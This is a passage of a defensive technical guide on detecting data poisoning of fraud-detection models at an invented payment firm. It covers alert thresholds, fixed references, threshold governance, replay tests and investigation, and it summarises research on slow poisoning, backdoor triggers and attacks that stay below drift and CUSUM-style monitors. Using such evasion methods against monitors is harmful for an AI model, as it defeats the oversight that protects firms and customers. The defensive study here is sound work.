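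Software for monitoring data streams often includes the Page-Hinkley test and ADWIN (adaptive windowing). The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM that compares each value with the running average. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. As Pinto and colleagues note, both methods normally take the model's errors as input, and measuring errors requires labels. At the invented firm, both methods might therefore detect a rise in missed fraud two months late. Either method can also run on daily holds, scores or analyst overrides, which need no final outcomes, but an alert then shows only that those figures have changed.

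### The alert budget

A false-alert rate that is acceptable for one series can be unworkable for hundreds. Suppose the invented firm monitors four measures in each of 75 segments, which makes 300 series, and tests each one every day. At a false-alert rate of 1% per test, it gets three false alerts a day, or 90 a month. If its team can properly investigate four a month, the rate per test has to be

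4 / (300 × 30) ≈ 0.04%

On average, each series may then raise a false alert only once in 2,250 days.

How much a lower false-alarm rate slows detection depends on the method. With a simple limit on each day's value, the firm has to raise the limit from 3 to about 3.5 standard deviations, which increases the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation from 44 days to about 160. With CUSUM, raising *h* from 5 to about 6.6 achieves the same false-alarm rate, and average detection time rises only from 10 days to about 14, by a standard approximation.

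The firm can also divide the false-alert budget unevenly. If attackers are most likely to target 20 of the series, it could allow those 20 two false alerts a month between them, a rate of 0.33% per test. The other 280 would share the remaining two, a rate of 0.024% per test. Testing narrow segments weekly instead of daily also uses less of the budget.

The firm cannot confirm such a low rate from the past data of a single series, since a year contains only 365 daily values. It can pool similar series to estimate the rate, then count the alerts that arrive. If there are far more than four a month, the calculation has probably left out a weekly pattern or other ordinary variation. Correcting the calculation is better than raising every threshold, which would also hide real changes.

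### Testing many series at once

Instead of limiting the number of false alerts, a firm can limit the expected share of its alerts that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Each day the firm ranks its 300 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with

*i* × *q* / 300

where *q* is the false discovery rate it will accept. It finds the last *p*-value that is within its limit and raises an alert for that series and every series ranked above it.

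Suppose *q* is 10% and the five smallest *p*-values are 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0009, 0.0012 and 0.0040. Their limits are about 0.0003, 0.0007, 0.0010, 0.0013 and 0.0017, so the first four produce alerts. A fixed limit of 0.04% would flag only the first. The procedure is therefore good at detecting a poisoned model that affects several segments at once. It has no such advantage when an attack affects only one series, because that series has to meet a limit of 0.03%.

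With a false discovery rate of 10%, a day when nothing is wrong has a 10% chance of producing any alerts, all of them false. That means about three days a month with false alerts, which fits the budget. But in a year with one attack, nearly all the alerts would be false, so a 10% false discovery rate does not mean that 90% of the year's alerts will be real.

Controlling the share of alerts that are false is harder over the whole life of a monitor. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting changes in many series, explains that giving each series its own average run length roughly controls the number of false alerts in a given period. Controlling the false share is stricter, and the evidence required for an alert can keep rising, so a late change may take a long time to detect. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) studies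 a compromise called error over patience, which measures a monitor's errors relative to how long it has been running. A small monitoring team can plan more easily around a limit on the number of alerts.

All of this becomes less reliable when the series depend on one another. One new gift-card promotion can change payment amounts, scores, holds and overrides together. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent series and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that holds for any kind of dependence divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/300, or about 6.3, so it misses more real changes. Overlapping time windows also create dependence. If the firm calculates PSI each day over the past seven days, one strange day can keep the alert active for a week.

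It makes sense to group related alerts and investigate each group as one case. The firm might group alerts that begin within two days of each other and share a segment, supplier or model release. Suppose its 300 series move in 30 blocks of ten, and all ten series in a block cross their thresholds together. A false-alert rate of 1% per test still gives 90 false alerts a month, but only nine cases. The firm could keep to four cases a month with a rate of 0.44%, ten times the rate it could allow if the series were independent. Real series are only partly dependent, so the firm should count how many cases its own past data would have produced.

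Grouping alerts may help an attacker who acts during a sale, because staff may attribute the whole group to the sale. Before closing a group, the investigator should check that the explanation accounts for every alert in it. For example, a sale may explain a rise in gift-card purchases, but not why one reviewer is reversing fraud labels.

### Thresholds based on cost

SAS, a statistical-software company, lists three ways to design a CUSUM chart: by average run length, error probability, or economic cost. To design one by economic cost, a firm has to estimate the cost of a false alert and the loss from each day an attack continues.

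Suppose an investigation at the invented firm takes $2,000 of staff time. While it lasts, the firm holds 100 honest customers' payments, each of which costs it $10 in lost sales and complaints. A false alert then costs $3,000. If an undetected attack costs $3,000 a day and would otherwise continue for 30 days, an investigation could save up to $90,000. An alert is therefore worth investigating if it has more than about a 3% chance of being real.

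The same figures can help the firm choose *h*. The table below assumes 300 independent series and one attack a year. Each attack changes one series by one standard deviation and ends when the monitor detects it. The yearly cost is the cost of false alerts plus the loss before detection.

| *h* | False alerts a year | Average days to detect | Yearly cost if an attack costs $3,000 a day | Yearly cost if it costs $30,000 a day |
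|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 235 | 10 | $740,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 6.6 | 47 | 14 | $180,000 | $550,000 |
| 8 | 11 | 16 | $83,000 | $520,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | $66,000 | $610,000 |

If an attack costs $3,000 a day, the firm does best with only a couple of false alerts a year, even though its team could handle about four a month. The firm therefore doesn't need to use its whole alert budget. If an attack costs $30,000 a day, the best threshold falls only from 8 to 6.6, so the firm doesn't need a precise estimate of the cost.

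Attack frequency is the least certain input, given the lack of confirmed cases. The last column shows the firm's cost with ten attacks a year at $3,000 a day. A firm that can't tell whether to expect one attack a year or ten could reasonably choose a threshold of 8, which is close to the cheapest in both cases.

The harm from a false alert also depends on how the firm responds. If an analyst only looks at some records, no customer suffers and the threshold can be lower. If the firm automatically holds payments, the threshold should be higher.

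### Combining weak and strong signals

Another way to reduce false alerts is to alert on weak signals only when they occur together. A shift in scores or a rise in overrides often has a harmless cause, but an attack is more plausible if both occur in the same segment on the same day.

Suppose the invented firm lets each of its 300 series signal at the 1% level but opens a case only when at least two of the four measures in a segment signal on the same day. Four measures make six possible pairs. If the measures were independent, the number of false cases would be about

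75 × 6 × 0.01² × 30 ≈ 1.4 a month

compared with 90 single alerts. The length of time allowed for agreement matters a great deal. If the two signals could be up to six days apart, the number of agreeing pairs would rise to almost 18 a month.

The calculation also fails if both measures come from the same data. The firm calculates its hold rate directly from the model's scores, so a shift in the scores will often change the hold rate too. If one pair of measures in each segment were so closely related that half of the first measure's signals came with a signal from the second, that pair alone would produce about 11 false cases a month. The firm should require the two signals to come from different sources, such as the model's scores and customers' disputes.

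Requiring agreement has a cost, because some attacks, such as label flipping by an insider, may disturb only one measure. A few strong signals should therefore open a case alone. These are mostly events that should never happen without a record explaining them, so the firm does not need a statistical test to interpret them. The invented firm might use these rules:

| Signal | Rule for opening a case |
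|---|---|
| Bulk label change | One account changes more than 20 fraud labels in an hour without an approved request |
| Label edited outside the case system | Any fraud label changes with no matching action by a reviewer |
| Altered training file | The file's checksum does not match the recorded one |
| Extreme value of any measure | Chance would produce it less than once a year across all 300 series, or about 0.001% per test |
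| Moderate change in inputs, scores, holds, overrides or disputes | A second measure from a different source also signals in the same segment that day |

Bulk label changes can be legitimate. A card network may send a batch of late chargebacks, or a team may correct a coding error that affected thousands of records. An approved request that lists the records and the reason for the change prevents a false alert in these cases. Someone other than the person making the change has to approve the request, or an insider could write one to cover up an attack.

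A case opened in this way still needs a severity level, which determines who must respond and how quickly.

### Who may change a threshold

Anyone who can change a threshold can switch off an alert without touching the data. An insider might raise the threshold for gift-card holds a week before a poisoned model goes live. Lowering thresholds can help an attacker just as much, because a flood of false alerts may hide the real one. Honest staff can also weaken a monitor, since a tired team has good reason to prefer higher thresholds that produce fewer alerts.

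The model's developers and the analysts who handle alerts should be able to propose a threshold change, but someone independent of both groups should approve it. The proposal should include a replay of the past six months with the old and new thresholds, listing every alert the change would have added or removed. If the change would remove an alert that led to a confirmed problem, the approver should normally refuse it.

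For each change, the firm should record:

- the old and new values and the series they apply to
- who proposed the change and who approved it
- the reason, the replay results and the time it took effect
- the date on which the firm will review it

People who can change thresholds should not be able to edit the log of those changes. The log is also worth monitoring, because a looser threshold followed by a burst of label changes in the same segment is suspicious.

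Staff sometimes have to silence an alert quickly, for example when a broken data feed triggers it every hour. They should be able to do so for a limited time, perhaps 72 hours, while the monitor keeps recording the values. Nobody should permanently loosen a threshold while a case involving that series is open. After any permanent change, the firm can run the old threshold silently for a month to see what it would have caught.

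Thresholds that update themselves need limits as well. SAMM's percentile threshold, for example, rises when recent values are high, so a long disturbance can make the monitor less sensitive without anyone approving the change. The firm can cap the threshold and require approval to raise the cap.

Potgieter and colleagues recommend using the same settings for every portfolio, so that nobody can pick the ones that give a convenient result. A firm that monitors for poisoning has good reasons to treat segments differently, because attackers prefer some segments and losses vary between them. It can still prevent people from picking convenient settings by applying one written formula to all segments and varying only the inputs, such as the expected daily loss.

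## Detecting slow poisoning and testing the monitor

An alert threshold limits how far results can move from a reference period, and many monitors move that period forward as new data arrive. This prevents repeated alerts about changes that staff have already explained. But it also lets an attacker alter a model in small steps, each of which soon becomes part of what the monitor treats as normal. A firm can counter this by keeping some reference periods fixed. It should then test the monitor with simulated attacks, because it probably has no confirmed attack of its own to learn from.

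### Fixed and moving references

The invented firm normally holds 3,500 payments a week. Suppose it retrains weekly for a time, and poisoning makes each new model hold 2% fewer payments than the one before. The true amount of fraud stays constant. In the first week, holds fall by 70, to 3,430. If holds vary only by chance, a weekly count has a standard error of about 59 (the square root of 3,500), and the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 83. The fall is therefore about 0.8 standard errors, too small to investigate.

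Comparing each week with the last doesn't help later either. In week 26, holds fall by only 42 from the week before, or about 0.65 standard errors, even though the firm by then holds about 2,070 payments a week, 41% fewer than at the start.

Suppose the firm also compares each week with a fixed reference, measured over enough earlier weeks to make its error negligible. After four weeks, holds are about 272 below this reference, or about 4.6 standard errors. A limit of three standard errors would have raised an alert in week 3. Frauds usually make up 30% of the payments this firm holds. If the same share of the missing holds are frauds, about 120 extra frauds have gone through by the end of week 3, and about 6,300 by the end of week 26.

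With its normal monthly retraining, the firm would see the same decline as a drop of nearly 8% at each release. That is a change of about 3.3 standard errors from one week to the next, which staff would probably notice unless they dismissed it as an ordinary effect of the new model. To stay hidden, an attacker would need to take smaller steps over a longer campaign.

Fixed references cause repeated false alerts when customers change. Suppose customers gradually adopt a phone app that confirms their identity, and this alone reduces holds by 0.5% a week. The fixed reference would raise an alert in about week 11 and nearly every week afterwards. After a year, holds would be 23% below the reference. Staff who had been ignoring the alert for months would find it hard to notice a further fall caused by poisoning.

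Resetting the reference stops these alerts, but if staff reset it after every alert without finding the cause, they have only created a reference that moves in larger steps. In the 2% example, they would reset it about every three weeks while the attack continued. A reset should therefore need the same independent approval as a threshold change, and evidence from outcomes, such as an audit of recently approved payments. The firm should also keep the original reference and limit the total movement it will accept without a full review, perhaps to 10% a year, which can catch a series of resets that each looked reasonable.

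Most firms will need both a moving reference, which detects sudden changes even after customers have drifted far from their old habits, and a fixed one, which detects slow changes. A frozen model can help explain a gap. If its holds also fall by 0.5% a week, customers have probably changed, but if only the live model's holds fall, retraining is the likelier cause. CUSUM also needs a fixed target, because if the firm keeps re-estimating the target from recent data, it will shift with the attack.

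### From network traffic to drift detectors

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested gradual poisoning against a detector that learned the main patterns in a network's traffic and flagged whatever didn't fit them. Using measurements from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes, they simulated an attacker who added traffic along one route until the detector accepted large swings there, then tried to flood that route without detection.

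On clean data, the detector missed 4% of these floods. After a week of poisoning that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed half. Letting the detector learn more patterns didn't protect it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated three poisoning schemes against the same type of detector and developed a defence.

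In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) examined neural-network detectors that guard industrial control systems and keep learning while in service. One remedy for slow poisoning in any system that keeps learning is to train on a mixture of old and new records. If the hypothetical firm trained on 12 months of payments with equal weight, one poisoned month would supply only a twelfth of the data. But the model would learn new kinds of fraud more slowly, and an attacker who continued for a year could still influence all 12 months.

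Attackers can also target the software that detects drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe two types of poison. Instance-based poison consists of separate records with flipped labels or altered fields. It usually doesn't set off a false drift alarm, but it can distort how a model adapts to a real change. Concept-based poison consists of many records that together form a consistent false pattern. It can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed, or contradict a real change so strongly that the model fails to adapt to it.

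If a false alarm automatically starts retraining, the attacker influences when the firm trains as well as what it trains on. Korycki and Krawczyk also warn that false patterns can use up experts' time for labelling records. A payment firm can limit this by reserving some of that time for its random audits.

In their first experiment, Korycki and Krawczyk flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels in 12 data streams, none of them financial. They compared five existing drift detectors with a new one that limits the effect of suspicious records on its own training. Models that relied on the existing detectors lost accuracy as the poison increased, often falling to near chance. Models that used the new detector showed no sharp decline even at 25%. The paper's summary measure of robustness is unreliable, though, because its formula defines a loss but the results treat higher values as better. Even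 the 5% rate would mean 150,000 false labels a month at the invented firm, far more than a careful attacker would risk.

The slowest drift a monitor can detect differs between systems. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the observations of software agents in four simulated environments and tested three families of detector. There was always a sharp threshold, and detectors quickly flagged drift faster than this but treated slower drift as normal variation. A formula for the threshold explained 89% to 97% of the variation within each environment but only 45% across environments, so a payment firm cannot rely on a threshold measured on another system. Every detector also missed corruption that rose and fell in a regular wave, which is a good reason to test more than steady declines.

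### Attacks on a model and its drift detector together

Some security teams use a second model to pick out records that look unlike the training data and send them to analysts. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this arrangement for malicious software. To succeed, a malicious file had to be classified as harmless and rank outside the 500 most unusual new files, which analysts would inspect. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and could add only harmless, correctly labelled files carrying a backdoor trigger.

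With 100 poisoned files in the training data, 87% to 100% of the triggered malware evaded a classifier trained on one of the two datasets. Poisoning explains little of this, because 96% to 100% of malware with the same trigger evaded the classifier when the training data were clean. Poisoning made more difference for Android software when the attacker could make only small changes. In that case, 4,000 poisoned files raised the success rate from 71–72% to 87–88%.

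Attempts to fool both the classifier and the drift detector had less predictable results. Some detectors compress each file into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild the file from it. As the amount of poison grew, these detectors used more of this compressed representation to distinguish the poisoned files, and they moved files with the trigger away from ordinary harmless ones. The triggered malware then looked more unusual, so adding poison could make the attack less successful.

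Payment firms should test the model and its monitor together, since an attack that succeeds against one may fail against the other. They should also test with small amounts of poison, because the largest amount isn't always the most dangerous. It would also be sensible to keep one copy of the drift detector that never trains on recent records.

The success rates don't apply directly to finance. Yang and colleagues retrained the models only once, so they did not test a slow campaign, and every record they added for retraining was poisoned. They also assumed that analysts labelled every added file correctly, whereas fraud labels arrive late and are often wrong. Analysts in the experiment inspected 8% of the new files in one dataset (500 of about 6,200) and 12% in the other (500 of about 4,100). The invented firm reviews only 0.5% of its payments, which gives an attacker much more opportunity.

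### Limiting what an attacker can accumulate

In accumulative poisoning, a series of small updates prepares a model so that later poison does more damage. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) proposes a measure called memorization discrepancy, which separated poisoned from clean images better in a simulated stream. The paper's defence uses this measure to selectively correct suspicious records. The experiment used a standard set of small photographs, so the method's value for payments is unknown.

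Another approach is to prove a limit on the damage without trying to identify the poison. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a model that updates after every record and an attacker who can watch each update before choosing the next poisoned record. If θ stands for the model's current parameters, *z* for a poisoned record and θ′ for the parameters after the next update, then in the long run

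average loss ≤ the largest value of [E λ(θ′) + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)] over all permitted θ and *z*

Here ℓ(θ) is the loss the attacker wants to increase, E is the average over clean and poisoned records, λ is a function the defender chooses, and *B* is the right-hand side. At every step, the loss is at most *B* plus the expected fall in λ. Over many steps, the rises and falls in λ cancel, apart from the first and last values, so the average loss cannot stay above *B*. The defender looks for the λ that gives the smallest *B*.

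An attacker does not always gain by poisoning data for longer. Suppose a model keeps a running average by moving its estimate a small, fixed fraction of the way towards each new record's value. If 1% of records are poisoned and each poisoned value must be within $1,000 of the true average, the attacker can shift the estimate by only about $10 on average, however long the attack lasts.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that payment data rarely meet. Every record must have the same chance of being poisoned, the poison must stay within fixed limits, and the clean data must not drift. Bose and colleagues found usable bounds only for averages and linear classifiers, while many fraud teams use decision trees. In tests on images with 1% to 5% poison, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the bound. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a company article about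 the work, mentions fraud detection as a possible use but reports no test on it.

A payment firm can still use the principle by limiting how much of the training data any one source can supply. The invented firm might cap each merchant at 0.1% of a month's records, or 3,000, and keep only a sample of the records from any merchant that exceeds the cap. It could set similar limits for groups of accounts that share a device or bank account. An attacker with many unconnected accounts could get around these limits, but opening and maintaining them would cost money and leave more evidence.

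### Replaying past data with simulated poisoning

A replay test runs the monitor on past data as if the data were arriving for the first time. For the invented firm, the test might work as follows:

1. **Copy a year of records into an isolated environment.** The environment has no write access to live systems, and every altered record carries a mark that the real training job rejects.
2. **Replay the records in order.** Each label appears only on the date when the firm originally received it, and the test retrains the model every month. Without the real delays, the monitor would look faster than it is.
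3. **Run the unaltered data first.** The alerts from this run show the normal workload.
4. **Add simulated poisoning.** The test repeats the same year with different routes, amounts and speeds.
5. **Measure detection delay, false alerts a month and loss before detection.**

Three routes, four amounts and four speeds make 48 scenarios. Each scenario requires 12 monthly trainings, so the firm needs 576 training runs, which would take 24 days on one machine at an hour per run. It should repeat the most important scenarios with different randomly chosen records, because a single detection could be due to chance.

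For a simple count, staff can estimate what to expect before they start. The table uses the earlier example of weekly retraining and a limit of three standard errors.

| Weekly fall in holds | First change from the previous week, in standard errors | Week when the gap from a fixed reference passes the limit | Extra frauds missed by the end of that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 11 | 340 |
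| 1% | 0.4 | 6 | 220 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 3 | 120 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 2 | 150 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 1 | 100 |

Individual delays will vary by chance, but if the replay gives a typical delay of ten weeks for a 2% fall, the test software probably has a fault. Delay and loss need separate measures because, as the table shows, the 5% fall triggers an alert sooner than the 2% fall but lets more fraud through before then.

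**Detection delay** should run from the first poisoned record to the first relevant alert. The firm should also record the delay from the release of the first poisoned model, since losses usually begin then. Some simulated attacks will go undetected for the whole replay, and leaving them out would make the average delay look too short, so it is better to report the share detected within 30, 60 and 90 days.

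The unaltered run is used to estimate the rate of **false alerts**. If it produces 48 alerts in a year, the average is four a month, though because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from about three to five. Someone should investigate a sample of these alerts, because the past data may already contain real poisoning.

**Loss before detection** is the extra fraud that the poisoned model lets through compared with the model from the unaltered run. Both models must score the same payments. The firm never learned the outcomes of payments it originally blocked, so it has to leave those payments out or estimate their outcomes separately. It should also add the loss during the usual wait between an alert and a response.

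The people who design the simulated attacks should know how the monitor works, because a real insider might. For example, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that got past CUSUM-style screening in simulated control tasks by keeping the poison close to the model's normal error. But the people who tune the thresholds should not see all the scenarios in advance. They could use the first six months of data for tuning and leave the rest for the final test.

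The firm should repeat the test after any major change to its model, data sources or monitor. For instance, if it adds a fixed reference, it should rerun the old scenarios and check whether slow attacks trigger alerts earlier without producing more alerts than the team can handle.

### Staff exercises

A replay can show whether an alert would have appeared, but not whether anyone would have acted on it. The firm can find that out by placing a simulated case in a training copy of its alert system and timing the staff's response. Two people outside the monitoring team should know the details and be able to stop the exercise if staff are about to interrupt real payments.

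Slow poisoning needs its own exercise. Staff might receive four monthly reports, each with a slight fall in gift-card holds and a plausible explanation for it. The organisers then check whether anyone compares the fourth report with a reference from before the first. In another exercise, a sale or a software update should be the true cause of the change, so that staff don't learn to call every exercise an attack.

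The organisers should record when someone first opens the case, when it reaches a person with authority to act, and what that person decides. They should also run some exercises at night or when a key employee is away. If the software raises an alert within a day but nobody reads it for two weeks, a more sensitive threshold won't fix the delay.

### Public data and the limits of simulation

A researcher or small firm without enough data of its own can start with Feedzai's Bank Account Fraud suite, released in 2022. Its six synthetic datasets are modelled on real applications to open bank accounts, and each has a million records spread over eight months. Because the data change over time and fraud is rare in them, the suite is more suitable for drift tests than a dataset with no dates.

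Testing on these data can't replace replaying the firm's own records. The data give only the month of each application, so they cannot test daily or weekly alerts. They cover account applications, not payments, and have no history of label changes, disputes or analyst decisions. A tester could invent those records, but the results would depend heavily on how realistic the invented records were. The data also span only eight months, which leaves little time to test a slow attack if the first few months have to serve as the reference.

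Simulated attacks on real records have limits too. The records cannot show how customers and fraudsters would react to the poisoned model. Real fraudsters, for example, might send more payments once they notice that more are getting through. The test also covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and does not measure how often real attacks occur. Even if the monitor detects all 20 randomly generated attacks of one kind, the firm can be 95% confident only that the monitor would detect at least 86% of attacks generated in the same way.

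## Investigating an alert

Most alerts will have nothing to do with poisoning, even if the monitor works well. Investigators need to dismiss the harmless ones quickly without destroying the evidence of a rare real attack. For a risk control model, a sensible order of work is:

1. Preserve the data, labels, model versions and logs.
2. Confirm that the signal is real.
3. Rule out a broken feed, a new release, a policy change and a seasonal pattern.
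4. Test between ordinary drift, a new fraud pattern, evasion and poisoning.

### How much an alert proves

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone poisons the invented firm's data in a given month. If that happens, the monitor has an 80% chance of raising an alert. In a month without poisoning, it still has a 20% chance of raising one. Out of 10,000 such months, ten involve poisoning, and eight of those produce an alert. The other 9,990 months produce 1,998 alerts. The probability of poisoning after an alert is therefore

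8 / (8 + 1,998) ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose investigators find something 50 times likelier under poisoning than otherwise, such as a batch of fraud labels that someone changed outside the case system. The probability rises to

(50 × 8) / (50 × 8 + 1,998) ≈ 17%

Another finding of the same strength would raise the probability to about 91%, but only if the two findings are independent. If one database fault could have produced both, the second would raise it much less.

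The 0.1% starting probability is a guess, since no firm appears to have confirmed a case. If it were 1% instead, the probability of an attack would be about 4% after the alert and 67% after the first finding. In the earlier cost example, a full investigation was worthwhile if that probability was above about 3%. An alert that leaves it at 0.4% justifies only cheap checks, and the firm should spend more only if those checks find something suspicious.

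Evidence on how closely drift alarms track poisoning is limited. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned the training data of five tree-based models that learn continuously from a stream of network traffic. They either flipped labels or added noise to the other fields, and checked whether a drift detector's alarms coincided with the altered records. When they flipped labels, no alarms did. With noise in 40% of the records, one model's predictions set off 24 alarms, of which one coincided with an altered record. A Hoeffding tree, a decision tree designed for data streams, produced 13 alarms even with clean labels, and the same number with 40% of the labels flipped.

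These results are difficult to interpret. If 40% of the records are altered, alarms raised at random should coincide with an altered record about 40% of the time. If every label is flipped, as in some of the trials, an alarm on the training stream would almost certainly coincide with an altered record. The detector monitored the models' predictions, so the low overlap may come from comparing positions in two different sets of records. The Hoeffding tree's accuracy was also identical with 0% and 40% of labels flipped, and its scores match those of a model that gives every record the most common label. The study supports Nwokoye and colleagues' cautious conclusion that a drift alarm is not conclusive proof of poisoning, but it does not show that drift detectors fail to detect label flipping.

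### Preserving the evidence

Investigators should copy the evidence before they question anyone or repair anything, because a repair can overwrite it and an insider may be on the team that receives the alert. They need:

- the raw records and the exact training set behind each recent version
- every label with its full history
- the model files, feature code, settings and cut-offs
- the monitor's thresholds and readings
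- the access logs for all of these

The copies should go to storage that the model's developers and reviewers cannot change, each with a checksum and a note of who made it and when. The firm also has to suspend any job that deletes old files.

Firms often don't keep logs long enough. Even the newest records used to train the invented firm's live model are two to three months old. If the firm deletes its access logs after 30 days, the evidence of who changed a label is usually gone before the label can affect any payments. Keeping these logs for a year or more costs little.

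### Checking the ordinary causes

Suppose the alert concerns gift-card purchases, and the number held each day has fallen from 50 to 10. Someone other than the monitor's developer should recount the holds from the raw records. The fall might come from a day of incomplete data, a duplicated file or a changed merchant code. The investigator should also read a few dozen of the affected payments. If the monitor produces a ranked list like the ones in SAMM's alert reports, the investigator can start there.

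The investigator next checks the firm's change records around the date of the alert for a cause other than poisoning. A new blocking rule may be stopping gift-card fraud before it reaches the model, or a supplier may have changed a field. Holds may also fall every June. For an unexplained drop in visits to an online shop, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) suggests consulting records of marketing campaigns, data-processing errors and when each feature was last updated, as well as news of competitors' sales.

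Investigators should close an alert only when their explanation fits the size, timing and location of the change. A new release on the same day is not enough of an explanation, because poisoning also reaches the live model through releases. Investigators have to find out what in the new version caused the change.

### Separating data faults from real shifts

A partial explanation is harder to deal with. Suppose a device field also started arriving blank for 30% of gift-card payments that week. That fault may explain only part of the fall.

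Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing such faults on older records whose outcomes are known. The method has four steps:

1. **Copy the fault.** If a field is now blank for 30% of customers, blank it for 30% of the older records and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
2. **Match the current customers.** Give the older records new weights so that their mix resembles today's, using only fields that the fault has not touched.
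3. **Run the model** on these records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This gives an estimate of its current performance.
4. **Undo one fault and run it again.** The difference is an estimate of what repairing that fault would gain.

Reproducing the fault matters because a broken pipeline can look like a change in behaviour. In one test, a model predicted which customers of a music service would cancel. Recorded listening fell either because customers listened less or because a failed link between two tables filled their activity with zeros. A standard method was used to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The method assumes that customers have changed, and its estimates were within 0.01 when they had listened less, but off by an average of 0.16 when the link had failed.

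Another test used loan-default data from Lending Club with simulated missing fields. Assuming that the model's accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 6.7 percentage points, and the combined method reduced this to 1.5. For F1, the combined method was slightly worse than assuming no change.

The invented firm can use the same idea without waiting for outcomes, because it only has to count holds. It blanks the device field in 30% of last month's gift-card payments and scores them again with last month's model. If daily holds fall from 50 to 44, the fault explains six of the 40 missing holds, and the firm continues to investigate the other 34.

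The method cannot identify poisoning. It assumes that similar customers still have similar outcomes, which may not hold in a new fraud pattern. In a 12-week illustration with the music service, it missed a sharp fall in performance when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults and in most tests assumed that engineers had already found them. They did not cover faulty labels, and caution that the results may not extend to continually retrained models. The method is most useful for showing whether a known data fault is large enough to explain an alert.

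### What each explanation predicts

If simple causes don't explain the alert, investigators can compare the evidence with what each remaining explanation predicts. The table includes data faults because they often occur alongside another cause.

| Explanation | Inputs | Labels | Scores | Older model versions | Access logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | One field or supplier changes abruptly | No immediate change | Shift when the fault begins | Shift too, if they use the field | A failed job or a software update |
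| Ordinary drift | Gradual change across many customers | Outcomes change slowly and agree with other records | Shift gradually, with no link to a release | Usually shift in a similar way | Nothing unusual |
| New fraud pattern | A new group of similar payments | Disputes rise weeks later | Many of the new frauds score low | Score them low too | Nothing unusual |
| Evasion | Repeated attempts with small variations | Disputes follow accepted payments | Cluster just below the cut-off | May catch payments that the attacker tuned to the live model | Nothing unusual, unless someone looked up scores or rules |
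| Poisoning through submitted records | Similar records from linked accounts, weeks or months before the change | Almost no bad outcomes, or "legitimate" labels that disputes later overturn | Fall for one segment or trigger when a new version goes live | Versions trained before the records still score the frauds high | Nothing unusual |
| Poisoning through changed labels | Normal | Contradict refunds or case notes | Fall for the affected segment when a new version goes live | Versions trained before the changes still score the frauds high | Bulk edits, or edits with no matching case |

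Clean access logs make it less likely that an insider poisoned the training data, but an outsider could have done so without access to the firm's systems, by sending it ordinary-looking payments. A new kind of fraud can also poison the model, because unreported fraud enters the next training set labelled as legitimate. The firm may therefore have both problems by the time the alert appears.

### Comparing versions trained before and after

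The most informative test is to score the same records with model versions trained before and after the suspected date. Suppose twelve linked gift-card merchants began trading in March. Because labels take 60 days to arrive, the June version is the first to learn from most of their payments. The firm runs the May and June versions on the 50 gift-card frauds in its trusted set, choosing each version's cut-off so that it holds 500 payments a day. The May version catches 40 of the frauds, and the June version 18.

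A change in customers cannot explain this difference. But the June version may also have new features, different settings or updated software, and it learned from a month of other new data. The firm therefore needs to retrain the June version with everything unchanged except the suspect records.

Suppose the twelve merchants supplied 2,400 payments. A model retrained without them catches 39 of the 50 frauds, so nearly all the damage has disappeared. As a control, the firm retrains the model without 2,400 payments from other gift-card merchants, and that model catches 18 or 19. Adding the suspect payments to the May training set should reproduce the damage. The firm should repeat each run several times. It should also choose the suspects before it sees any results, because if it tries hundreds of groups, one will eventually seem to matter by chance.

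Pradhan and colleagues use the same kind of test to explain bias, but they also consider altering records instead of deleting them. A fraud team can do this by having the suspect labels independently re-reviewed, correcting any that are wrong, and retraining the model. This keeps the genuine information in the other fields and directly tests whether the labels caused the harm.

Several things can still mislead the investigator:

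- **Honest records can have the same effect.** If gift-card purchases really had become safer, removing the records that showed this would also bring back the old behaviour. The retraining test identifies which records changed the model, and only verified outcomes can show whether the change was a mistake.
- **The older version may be poisoned too.** In a slow attack, there may be no clean version from just before the suspected date, so the firm should compare several versions going back a year or more.
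- **An evader may have tuned payments to the live model.** An older version might catch those payments simply because it is different. Frauds collected before the attack, such as those in the trusted set, avoid this problem.
- **Removing the records may not remove their influence.** False labels may also have distorted features such as a merchant's past fraud rate, and later training sets may contain frauds that the poisoned version let through. The firm has to recalculate those features and look for the later records.
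- **The suspects may be only part of the poison.** The damage may remain if other merchants supplied the same pattern, so a negative result does not clear the first twelve.

If investigators suspect a backdoor, they should also score the disputed payments that prompted the alert, and copies of those payments with one field changed at a time.

### Poison traceback

The retraining test needs a list of suspects. If provenance records and linked accounts don't supply one, software can search the training data for it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for neural networks that works backwards from a single wrong decision:

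1. **Supply the evidence.** The investigator provides the misjudged input, the wrong answer, the model and its complete training data.
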